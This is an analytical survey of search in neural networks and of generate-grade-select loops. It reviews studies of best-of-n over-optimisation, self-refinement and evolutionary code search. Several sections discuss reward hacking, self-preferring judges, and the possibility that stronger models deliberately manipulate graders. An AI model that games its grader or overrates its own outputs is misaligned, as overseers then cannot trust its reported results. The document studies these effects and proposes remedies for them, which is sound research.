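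This is closer to search, because there are two candidates and what each would lead to affects the choice. But the probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability without a separate step that compares the two lines. A search could also score its candidates separately, as best-of-n does, so the crucial issue is whether the scores come from working out the consequences or from recognising patterns that usually lead to a win. Cruz concludes that the study can't distinguish genuine planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

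A network can also find the right move but output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output was another move. The network showed the same signs of looking ahead in these puzzles as in the ones it solved. The correct moves were often sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves.

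The ranking of moves in the middle layers of Leela's network had almost no correlation with its final ranking, so later layers reordered the moves. *Searching for Search* had suggested a different pattern, in which transformers tend to find candidate answers early and then refine them.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the lost solutions to a learned preference for safety. When they shifted the activations of a late layer away from concern about the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions it had lost. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. The intervention shows that something like caution can override a tactical solution, although it doesn't identify the mechanism.

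The network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of the lost puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In those puzzles, a program that ran the network on the position after each of the two moves and kept the move with the higher estimate would have picked the correct one. That would be generate-grade-select with two candidates and the network's own grades. Leela's full external search recovered the lost solutions when it had enough time.

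Sandmann and colleagues also cite studies that found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and linked the planning to the networks' moves. Cruz cites a study of a recurrent Sokoban network, which can apply the same weights repeatedly. The limit on repeated evaluation doesn't apply to such a network, so its planning is weaker evidence about what a transformer can do in one pass.

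### Planning words

Chess and graph problems require some form of looking ahead. In ordinary text, a model can often do well by predicting one word at a time, but sometimes an early word depends on a later one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a network is planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words that lead up to it.

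Researchers studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model that was going to write "accountant" first had to choose between "a" and "an". The models that succeeded had internal features that represented the later word and caused them to write "an". This ability grew with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

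This is good evidence that a later word can influence the current one, but not that the network selects among several later words, because it could arrive at "accountant" directly and then produce the matching article.

Xu and colleagues measured how far ahead such information extends during written reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the test problems, and trained small adapters to predict later parts of the text from the activations at a given point. For the smaller model, the adapter's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined after that. Predictions of how long the reasoning would be were mostly poor.

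Parity gives a sharper test, because every remaining digit can reverse the answer. If a network had counted ahead internally, the adapters could have predicted the result before the written count was complete. With one digit still to count, their predictions were correct about 51% of the time for both models. After the last digit, they were correct 97% of the time for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B, so the models were working out the answer as they wrote.

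On general-knowledge questions, the adapters could often predict the answer from the first few tokens, as in the studies of early commitment above. But these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression rather than the result of a completed plan.

These results are evidence against a long hidden search for the final answer. They don't rule out a short search over the next step, because the adapters were used to detect the words the model went on to write, not alternatives it rejected. As *Searching for Search* notes, a negative probe result rules out only the kinds of representation the probe could have read. So neither study of language models shows the candidates and evaluations that internal search requires.

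### Choosing where to search next

In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) isolated the network's choice of where to search next by having a program supply everything else. The program holds a hidden tree of possibilities in which only a few endpoints earn a reward. Whenever the network visits a point in the tree, the program reveals the branches leading from it and a noisy estimate of that point's value. The network then chooses where to go next from all the branches revealed so far.

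The researchers proved that a three-layer transformer can carry out a simple greedy rule exactly. The first layer marks which places the network has visited and which it has only been shown. The second finds the unvisited places and gives each its parent's value, and the third picks the one with the highest value. More elaborate rules, which balance promising branches against unexplored ones, take twelve layers. The proof uses a simplified transformer and shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

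This fits the earlier expectation that a model should have no trouble finding the highest of its own café ratings.

Kim and colleagues then trained eight-layer transformers on records of different search rules. On trees with 64 endpoints, the networks performed about as well as the rules they had learned from, but their individual decisions closely matched only the simpler rules. Networks trained on rules that work down the tree branch by branch got similar results to those rules, but often assigned quite different probabilities to the next step. Performing as well as a search algorithm therefore does not show that a network runs that algorithm.

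Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, did much worse on the same kind of tree. It was no better than choosing branches at random, and letting it reason at length made it worse. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to search for academic papers by following links between them, using records from a stronger model guided by an external search rule.

| Model | The model chooses the next paper (% of targets found) | An external rule chooses (% of targets found) |
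|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 50.0 | 54.8 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that training can unlock a model's ability to search, but their figures suggest a narrower explanation. When the external rule made all the choices, fine-tuning still raised success from 28.6% to 54.8%, so most of the gain must have come from the steps the model still performed, such as estimating how promising each paper was. The external rule added very little. The percentages are consistent with 42 test problems, in which case the rule found one more paper before fine-tuning and two more after.

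### Internal and external search compared

External search escapes the limit on serial steps, but a model doesn't necessarily use the extra depth. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that language models considered in their written reasoning during a game of four-in-a-row. The models wrote out deep sequences of moves, but a strategy that ignored the deeper moves best explained their choices. Like Leela's hidden search, a written search can therefore contain useful analysis that doesn't decide the move.

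Changing the goal is easy in both kinds of search if the goal is part of the input. Saparov and colleagues' network accepts any point in the graph as its destination. A preference that training has built into the weights, such as Leela's caution, is harder to change. Sandmann and colleagues had to make a calculated change to the activations, and the network then stopped finding some solutions it had previously found.

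| | Internal search | External search |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Every point in a small graph; two lines of play in chess; unknown in language models | As many as the budget allows, from ten café names to tens of thousands of chess positions |
| Serial depth | Limited by the number of layers, though reach can double with each layer in graph search | Grows with every token, call or round, but the choice may depend on only part of it |
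| Evaluator | Learned weights, with extra copies needed unless each candidate has its own position in the text | One model, trained scorer or program, used as often as necessary |
| Readability | Requires probes and interventions, which can miss a search or mistake something else for one | Candidates and grades are readable, but written grades may not have determined the choice |
| Ease of changing the goal | Easy if the goal is in the input; otherwise requires retraining or steering, with possible side effects | Easy, by changing the prompt or the grader |

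## Experiments on selecting too hard against a faulty grader

If generate-grade-select optimises a grade, then selecting harder should eventually favour answers that the grader overrates, such as the confident-sounding ones in the earlier example. The grader's errors can do harm only if its grades influence which answer is chosen, so grades that keep rising while quality falls are evidence of that influence.

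This kind of failure doesn't show that the model has a goal. In best-of-n, a line of code picks the candidate with the highest grade, and the network's weights never change. The same failure would happen if the candidates were old letters instead of model outputs. The absence of failure doesn't show that nothing is being optimised, either. The grader may be accurate, and a pass/fail grader with fixed error rates limits the accuracy of the selected answers without lowering it.

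This kind of over-optimisation is also called reward hacking. Researchers often link it to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### A large scorer in place of people

Measuring how quality changes as n rises takes many judgements, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a scoring network of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" scorer labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs written by a GPT-3 model. The researchers trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. A small scorer then graded the answers in best-of-n, and the gold scorer measured the true quality of the selected answer.

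The gold score first rose with n and then fell, although the small scorer's own grades went on rising. The curve that fitted best was

gold score = d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, which grows with n. The constant α sets the initial gain from selection, and β sets how quickly the grader's errors cancel it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

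For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4 (invented values), the gold score peaks at about 12 samples, 0.63 standard deviations above an unselected answer. It falls to 0.46 at 100 samples and to zero at about 1,400.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger scorers had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped. Scorers of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

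The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because its answers started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This suggests that the grader was mainly at fault.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights so that its answers earn higher grades from the small scorer. Here the best fit was

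gold score = d × (α − β log d),

with different constants. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base distribution than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimise. When the researchers plotted gold scores against the small scorer's grades instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. One method rewrites the weights and the other leaves them alone, so a rise and fall in quality can't tell us whether the model itself has changed.

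Random errors like those in the earlier normal model don't explain the fall, because in that model quality keeps rising with n. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the small scorer was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the scorer learns to score them higher and continues to do so even when extra length no longer helps.

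The gold scorer was itself trained to imitate human preferences, so the experiment does not measure any errors it shared with the small scorers. The study also predates models that might deliberately manipulate a grader. The researchers considered their own models too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

### A grader that is almost always right

A grader can be accurate on nearly every answer and still fail under strong selection. Suppose it measures quality perfectly except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a higher grade than any accurately graded answer. Best-of-100 returns one of these worthless answers about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

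Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version of this result. They make three main assumptions:

- Success means high average true quality.
- The grader's error is the average squared difference between grade and quality, measured on answers the model ordinarily gives.
- The model must already give good answers with reasonable probability. Their "coverage coefficient" measures how much more probable a better model would make its own typical answers than the base model does. If the better model gives only the best 1% of the base model's answers, in the same proportions, the coefficient is 100. (This is not coverage in the earlier sense.)

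Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is good, but it also increases the loss that the grader's errors can cause. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by up to n, so the grader's average squared error can be up to n times as large on selected answers as on ordinary ones. The loss in quality can therefore grow with the square root of n. In the example above, the average squared error is 0.0001, which allows a loss of up to 0.1 with 100 samples and up to 1, the whole scale, with 10,000.

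Huang and colleagues show that losses of roughly this size can occur, and that in some cases no choice of n gives the best result the grader's information would allow. This is because n must be both large enough to find good answers and small enough to avoid the grader's mistakes.

The proposed remedy, inference-time pessimism, separates the two. It sets a threshold and never deliberately selects an answer graded below it. Above the threshold, an answer's chance of selection rises in proportion to how far its grade exceeds the threshold. A setting, β, controls how strongly the method favours high grades. With β = 0.01 in the example, the threshold is about 0.86, and the worthless answer becomes only about 14 times as probable as before, even if the program draws a million samples.

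In experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, the benefit depended on the grader. With 8,192 samples and the weakest of four graders, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the model's unselected answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest graders, both methods raised accuracy by about 12–13%. Many of the differences across the three test sets were too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best setting but gave best-of-n a fixed, very large number of samples.

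### Counting wins instead of average quality

The claim that best-of-n is suboptimal depends on how we measure success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use different assumptions, although Block also worked on the earlier paper:

- Success means a high win rate against a single ordinary sample, judged by true quality and not by the grader.
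- The grader's error is how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two ordinary answers is better.
- The base model must again cover the target. The measure here is how much of a better model's probability falls on answers that it makes more than M times as probable as the base model does.

Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that samples and grades answers, up to a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block argue that comparisons are more realistic than average scores, because people who train graders usually collect comparisons. Multiplying all of a grader's grades by ten would also leave its choices the same but greatly change its squared error.

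Suppose one essay in a thousand is a masterpiece worth a hundred times as much as a good essay, and the grader rates it as only good. Missing it lowers average quality a great deal but barely lowers the win rate, because a good essay already beats nearly every ordinary one. The earlier proof relied on rare answers with a large effect on the average, so the two results don't contradict each other. Average quality seems the better measure when the rare answer is a proof of an important theorem, and win rate seems better when people are choosing between two chatbot replies.

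According to both papers, drawing too many samples causes harm. As a simple remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n samples and returning a random one from the top-graded share, such as the top tenth. With the top tenth, the worthless answer in the example can become at most ten times as probable, whatever n is. The table applies both rules to that example.

| Samples | Average quality, best-of-n | Average quality, random pick from the top tenth |
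|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

Best-of-100 does better than the remedy, but knowing to stop near 100 requires knowing how often the grader fails. The remedy also requires choosing what top fraction of answers to pick from. With enough samples, picking from the top hundredth would give about 0.99, but it would do badly if worthless answers were more common.

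Soft best-of-n, which makes a weighted random choice among the samples, limits the damage in a similar way. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that it reduced over-optimisation, especially with poor graders. All these remedies optimise the grade less in order to get more of what the grade is supposed to measure.

### Distrusting unusual answers

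The remedies above limit selection without asking which high grades are likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify them. They train a small network to predict the grader's internal activations on typical answers. On an unusual answer the prediction tends to be poor, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the prediction error from the grade:

cautious grade = grade − λ × prediction error.

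They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and a grader called OASST. The table gives accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512, the largest number they tried. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test set | Grade only: best, then at 512 (%) | Grade and penalty (%) | Penalty only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
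| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but the last column suggests that the grades contributed little to this result. Ignoring the grade and choosing the most predictable answer did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. On those two sets, then, using the grader made selection worse even with the penalty. Choosing a typical answer is a little like majority voting.

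The scores outside GSM8K are surprisingly low. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is below chance for many of its tasks, which have only a few possible answers. The grader may have given high scores to answers from which the marking program couldn't extract a result. If so, part of the improvement came from avoiding badly formatted answers, and the same method might help less elsewhere.

The penalty depended on information from the grader. When the researchers had the small network predict a random network's activations instead, the best accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the corresponding version of their method.

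Another approach is to use several graders and take the lowest grade, or lower the grade when they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Graders trained in similar ways can make the same mistake, in which case their grades won't disagree.

### Five essays or every possible essay

A forum exchange about GPT-3 illustrates why a small number of samples usually gives sensible text even when the grader is crude. One commenter imagined two ways to get a 600-token essay praising a company. The first was to sample five essays and have a classifier pick the most positive one. The second was to consider every possible text of that length and return the one with the best combination of positivity and probability under GPT-3. The commenter predicted, without testing either method, that the first would give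 a reasonable essay and the second would give something like "good good good" repeated to the end.

Counting probability wouldn't rule out such nonsense, because a single ordinary essay is extremely improbable when so many others could have been written. If each of its 600 tokens has a probability of about 0.2, the whole essay has a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹⁹. Suppose GPT-3 has only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of starting to repeat "good", but then continues with a probability of 0.99 per token. The repeated text has a probability of about 10⁻²³, far higher than that of any particular ordinary essay. Sampling would still practically never produce it, because ordinary essays are so numerous that together they account for nearly all the probability.

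Choosing among five samples can make the repeated text at most five times as probable, so it is still practically never chosen. Maximising the classifier's score over all texts selects it. The two methods can use the same classifier, but they differ in how far selection can move the output away from what the model normally writes.

Another participant had argued that sampling text of a desired kind is nearly the same as maximising a score with a penalty for departing from ordinary text. This is true if the maximisation is over whole distributions, as with soft best-of-n, because the best distribution still spreads its probability over many texts. But choosing the single text with the highest score after the penalty is a different problem, and that text can be nonsense.

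Best-of-n can therefore be close to optimal as a distribution and still be a weak search for the highest-scoring text. People who worry about powerful optimisers usually have a strong search of this kind in mind, and generate-grade-select with five samples, or ten café names, is far weaker.

### When the model grades itself

The results on best-of-n also apply to self-grading. Huang and colleagues allow the grader to be derived from the model that writes the answers. Self-grading does change the kind of error to expect, because a model may overrate the features it tends to produce.

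In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one language model acted as both editor and judge of an essay, and the editor revised the essay each round in response to the judge's comments and rating. The judge's ratings rose over the rounds, but human ratings of the same essays levelled off or fell. The gap between them depended on the size of the model and on how much context the editor and the judge shared.

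The feedback affected the essays only because the model read it before rewriting; no code selected the highest-rated draft. Written grades and comments can apparently put some pressure on a model's output without a formal selection rule. Rising ratings alone are weaker evidence of this, since a judge that can see the earlier rounds may rate a draft higher just because it has been revised. Having the judge rate the drafts separately, in random order, would show how much of the rise came from the essays themselves. Unlike best-of-n, rewriting has no limit on how much more probable it can make a text, so it might produce unusual essays after only a few rounds.

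Models also tend to favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models including GPT-4 could often tell their own summaries from those of other models and people. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this, their preference for their own summaries changed along with it. This suggests that recognising a text as its own may contribute to a model's preference for it, though familiar wording could cause both.

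This bias need not affect best-of-n, because a model that adds a point to everything it has written still ranks its own eight samples in the same order. The bias does harm when the candidates come from different writers, or when samples more typical of the model get a larger bonus. It could also distort self-refinement. If a person writes the first draft and the model replaces more of it each round, the ratings may rise simply because the essay sounds more like the model.

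A model's preference for its own answers can also be justified, since a strong model's answers are often better. This is hard to check with summaries because a text has no single correct summary. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be marked right or wrong. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and this preference was usually justified. But strong models still tended to prefer their own wrong answers to correct ones. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference.

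## Observations of systems that repeat the loop

A loop can exceed the limits of best-of-n because the candidates that survive one round change what the model writes in the next. Suppose a program needs three correct parts, and the model gets each part right 10% of the time, independently. A single sample is completely right 0.1% of the time, so sixty samples include a complete solution in about 6% of cases. A loop could instead use three rounds of twenty samples. After the first round, a grader keeps a program whose first part is right, and the model rewrites only the rest. The next two rounds do the same for the second and third parts. Each round succeeds 88% of the time, so all three succeed 68% of the time.

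This works only if the grader can detect that a program is one-third right and the rewriting leaves the finished parts unchanged. A grader that reported only whether the whole program worked would have almost nothing to select in the first round.

### OpenDeepThink

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, describe a loop for competitive programming in which one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both writes and judges the solutions. Nothing runs the code until the end. For each problem, a control program takes these steps:

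1. It has the model write 20 solutions independently.
2. It pairs each solution with four others at random. For each of the 40 pairs, the model predicts which solution a contest's automatic judge is more likely to accept, and writes a sentence about each.
3. It turns the 40 results into a score for every solution.
4. It keeps the top five solutions unchanged and discards the bottom five.
5. It has the model rewrite the top fifteen, including the five it has kept, using the comments on each. The model may also drop the approach and start again. The five originals and fifteen rewrites make up the next 20.
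6. After three rounds of steps 2 to 5, it pairs each solution with ten others and submits the one with the highest score.

This takes 20 + 3 × (40 + 15) + 100 = 285 calls to the model. Most can run at the same time, so a problem takes about 27 minutes.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches:

probability that i beats j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of i − score of j)).

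The control program searches for the scores that best fit the 40 results, on a scale where a solution that scores one point higher than another should beat it 73% of the time. Beating a strong solution therefore raises a solution's score more than beating a weak one, which matters when each solution meets only four opponents.

Most of these steps have a counterpart in evolutionary search. The 20 solutions are the population, the score is their fitness, and rewriting is mutation, though the comments guide it. Keeping the best unchanged is called elitism. Each rewrite has only one parent, so there is no crossover. Fitness is purely relative, so a program can rank first even if all 20 are wrong.

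Zhou and colleagues tested the loop on 192 problems. They classed 64 as hard because at most 35% of the first samples were right.

| Solution | All problems (% right) | Hard problems (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| One random first sample | 61 | 11 |
| Top-ranked of the first 20 | 72 | 23 |
| Top-ranked after one round of rewriting | 80 | 42 |
| Top-ranked after two rounds | 79 | 42 |
| Top-ranked after three rounds and the final comparisons | 83 | 50 |
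| Coverage of the first 20 | 83 | 50 |

On the hard problems, repeating the loop more than doubled the accuracy of the top-ranked solution. The share of correct programs in the whole population also rose, from 11% to 36%, so both the candidates and the choice among them improved. Nearly all the improvement before the last stage came from the first round of rewriting. The last stage combines a third rewrite with more thorough comparisons, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The starting figures for hard problems are probably a little low, because the researchers used the same samples to calculate them and to decide which problems were hard.

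The final accuracy equals the coverage of the first 20 samples, so a program with access to the official tests could have matched it by selecting from those samples, without any rewriting.

The paper's main result is that the final solutions scored 405 points higher than single random samples in Elo, the rating system used for chess players and competitive programmers. On the 73 problems used for this comparison, a random sample was correct 80% of the time, the top-ranked initial solution 92%, and the final solution 96%. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from a single round of selection, and the loop solved about three more problems.

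On the hard problems, the full loop reached 50% accuracy, and two alternatives that used a similar number of calls did worse. Judging each of the first 20 solutions separately, 14 times each, gave 26%. Putting every solution through six rounds of self-refinement and then judging each one eight times gave 41%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the 9-point gap between self-refinement and the full loop entirely to selection, although the loop also produced slightly better candidates. The best test of whether repetition helps would be to use the same number of calls for more samples and pairwise comparisons, with no rewriting, but they don't report this.

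The reported results also overstate the advantage of comparing solutions in pairs. Given one right and one wrong program, the model picked the right one 86% of the time. When it judged each program separately, it was correct about both in only 59% of pairs, but most of the other pairs were ties in which it approved both programs. If a coin toss settled the ties, the reported error rates imply that separate verdicts would pick the right program about 79% of the time.

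An experiment tested the effect of the comments by rewriting 500 solutions, 306 of which were wrong. Rewriting without comments repaired 48 solutions and broke 4. Rewriting with comments from four comparisons repaired 74 and broke 6. Under the earlier model of repairs and breakages, both versions lead to an accuracy of about 88% or 89%, but rewriting with comments gets there faster. These estimates are rough because so few solutions were broken. The comments raised the repair rate by 26 percentage points on medium problems but only about 4 on hard ones.

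The loop did worse on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects. Two rounds lowered the accuracy of the top-ranked answer from 58.5% to 54.3% but raised the accuracy of a majority vote by 3.1 points. Accuracy rose in mathematics, physics and biology but fell in the humanities and social sciences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that repeated selection amplifies errors where the model is a poor judge. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but the evidence by subject is weak, since the rise in physics was one question out of six and the fall in the humanities and social sciences was two out of eight.

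### A model trained to check its own programs

In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained a ByteDance model with 36 billion parameters to judge whether programs were correct, using test results as the correct answers. This raised the share of correct programs among those the model approved from about 78% to 89%. They then trained it on the whole sequence of writing, checking and rewriting.

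In use, the system runs up to 16 separate threads of up to 16 rounds each. In every round, the model writes a program and gives eight independent verdicts on it. If all eight are positive, the thread stops. Otherwise, the model rewrites the program using one of the negative verdicts. The system returns the draft with the most positive verdicts across all threads and rounds. If drafts tie, it returns the earlier one, because rewriting can spoil a correct program.

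Unlike ordinary self-refinement, this system keeps every draft as a candidate. But it resembles evolution less than OpenDeepThink does, because each thread continues from its latest draft even if an earlier one was better, and successful threads never replace weak ones. Selection only determines when a thread stops and which draft the system returns.

One study compared repeated rewriting with independent sampling at the same number of tokens, using the same model as grader. On 456 difficult contest problems, a single attempt was right about 34% of the time. With 160,000 tokens per problem, one thread of rewriting reached about 49%, and choosing among independent programs reached 45%. Rewriting levelled off near 55% at about 500,000 tokens. Combining 16 threads with 16 rounds raised accuracy to 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens.

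Rewriting did worse than voting in Mirzaei's experiments, but here there were no matching answers to count, and the model had practised criticising and revising this kind of work. Its judgement still limited the results. With eight independent programs from an earlier version of the model, accuracy was 43% with one verdict per program and 48% with eight, while coverage was 54%. Zhang and colleagues also note that the full system only matched the coverage of 16 plain samples. At roughly 60,000 tokens each, those samples would use about 1 million tokens, so a perfect check could have produced the same accuracy with about a seventh of the tokens the full system used.

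### One round with many kinds of candidate

A system can also do well without repeating the loop. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one that uses three commercial models to generate up to 29 candidates for each coloured-grid puzzle, presenting the puzzles as text, pictures or programming tasks. Three calls to GPT-5.2 then each take all the candidates' reasoning in one prompt and return two answers. A program adds up these choices and submits two guesses, as the benchmark allows.

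At least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 public test grids. Submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120. The judges' selections solved 127, and the judges solved one more by assembling an answer that no candidate had given. In one puzzle, twelve candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight on another, and only one was right. The examples didn't settle how a pattern should behave at the edge of the grid, so the judges used the two guesses to cover both possibilities.

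Selecting answers by reading the reasoning therefore solved seven more grids than selecting them by vote, or about 4 percentage points. On the benchmark's hidden puzzles, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90. Much of that 20-point difference probably came from having many varied candidates, since a vote would have solved 72% of the public grids. But Land tuned the system on those public puzzles, so the public and hidden results are only roughly comparable.

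Land also tried iterative refinement and found that it made results worse by reducing the variety of ideas. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Committing early may do more harm when solving a puzzle that calls for an unusual idea than when fixing a bug in a program.

### Running the code between rounds

In the systems described so far, the final choice depends on a model's judgement. A loop can instead run each candidate and use the result as an outside check. Verbruggen, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o, one line of code at a time, in *Execution-Guided Within-Prompt Search for Programming-by-Example*.

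In one example, a function had to turn "Program-Synthesis" into "PS" and "Large--Language--Model" into "LLM". Splitting the text at each hyphen and taking the first letter of every piece fails on the second input, because the double hyphens create empty pieces. In the researchers' method, the model proposes several possible next lines. A program runs them, removes duplicates, and adds the remaining lines to the prompt with their outputs. Because these outputs show the empty pieces, the model can then write a line that skips them. The process stops when a line gives the right output for every example, or after eight rounds.

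The model selects lines by building on some and ignoring the rest, and the program never ranks them, so part of the search takes place in the model's text. Without the outputs, repeating the process was about as good as asking for a complete program. With them, one run of the search beat the best of four direct attempts on four of five sets of problems. On the fifth, which involved lists of numbers, writing whole programs worked better.

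*SFS* (Light, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats programming as optimisation, with the number of tests passed as the score. Its method, Scattered Forest Search, starts from several different programs and asks the model to suggest distinct ways to improve them. It shares what worked in one branch with the others, and uses a formula to balance exploring promising branches against exploring neglected ones. The table shows how often each search method submitted a correct program when it could generate up to ten with GPT-3.5, an old model. The columns are five sets of programming problems.

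| Method | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | Leetcode (%) | APPS (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program only | 58.5 | 64.9 | 30.0 | 16.0 | 1.8 |
| Rewriting one program repeatedly | 53.0 | 61.2 | 28.9 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary tree search | 59.8 | 65.4 | 31.7 | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| Best of ten samples | 65.2 | 64.4 | 33.3 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Scattered Forest Search | 67.1 | 65.7 | 36.7 | 20.5 | 4.2 |

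Scattered Forest Search scored highest on every problem set, but it beat best-of-ten by only 1 to 3.4 percentage points. On the 200 APPS problems, one percentage point is two problems. Repeatedly rewriting one program scored lower than submitting the first attempt.

The search's lead was small partly because the model wrote the tests itself, so running them was only partly an outside check. On APPS, the search found a correct program for 32.5% of problems, compared with 23.0% for best-of-ten, but faulty tests often led the search to submit a different program. On HumanEval, a simpler version of HumanEval+, giving the search three of the official tests raised its accuracy from 82.5% to 87.2%.

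Repeating the loop may also have mattered less than varying the prompts. In a separate test on HumanEval, Light and colleagues sampled ten programs independently and used model-written tests to choose one. With identical prompts, this method solved 72.5% of problems. When each prompt gave the model a different role, such as innovator or perfectionist, it solved 81.9%, almost as many as the full search.

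### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger evolutionary loop from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs any version and returns one or more scores. The system then takes a program from its database, gives it to a model along with other high-scoring programs, and requests edits. It applies the edits, runs the scoring function, and stores promising results for later rounds.

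Showing the model several earlier programs lets it combine their ideas, which is closer to crossover than anything in OpenDeepThink. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can also keep its database varied by balancing a program's score against differences in features such as length and complexity. Otherwise, descendants of one early success could fill the database.

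AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Anyone can check these results without trusting a model's judgement. They show that the system can find new solutions, but they don't measure how many the same model would have found by independent sampling.

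*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve and tests it on packing circles into a square. With 26 circles, a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full method. With 32, the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result but the baseline did not. Versions that drew on other programs for inspiration could also beat AlphaEvolve, but versions that only refined existing programs could not.

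A loop may still run out of ideas if they all come from one model. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compares an evolutionary loop with and without a step that searches for relevant research. On a molecular prediction task, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without the research step and to 0.815 with it.

Evolved programs can also fit their scoring function too closely. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AlphaEvolve may mix real discoveries with needless complexity. The researchers remove parts of an evolved algorithm and test what remains on the games used in the search and on new ones. If removing a part improves results on the new games, that part was probably a by-product of optimising the score.

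### Comparisons that builders choose

Most of this evidence comes from the people who built the systems, and they usually chose the comparisons. Zhou and colleagues tested each of two other Gemini models only on the difficulty level that suited it best. Verbruggen and colleagues matched budgets mainly by counting programs, and they counted a written explanation as one program although it used many more tokens.

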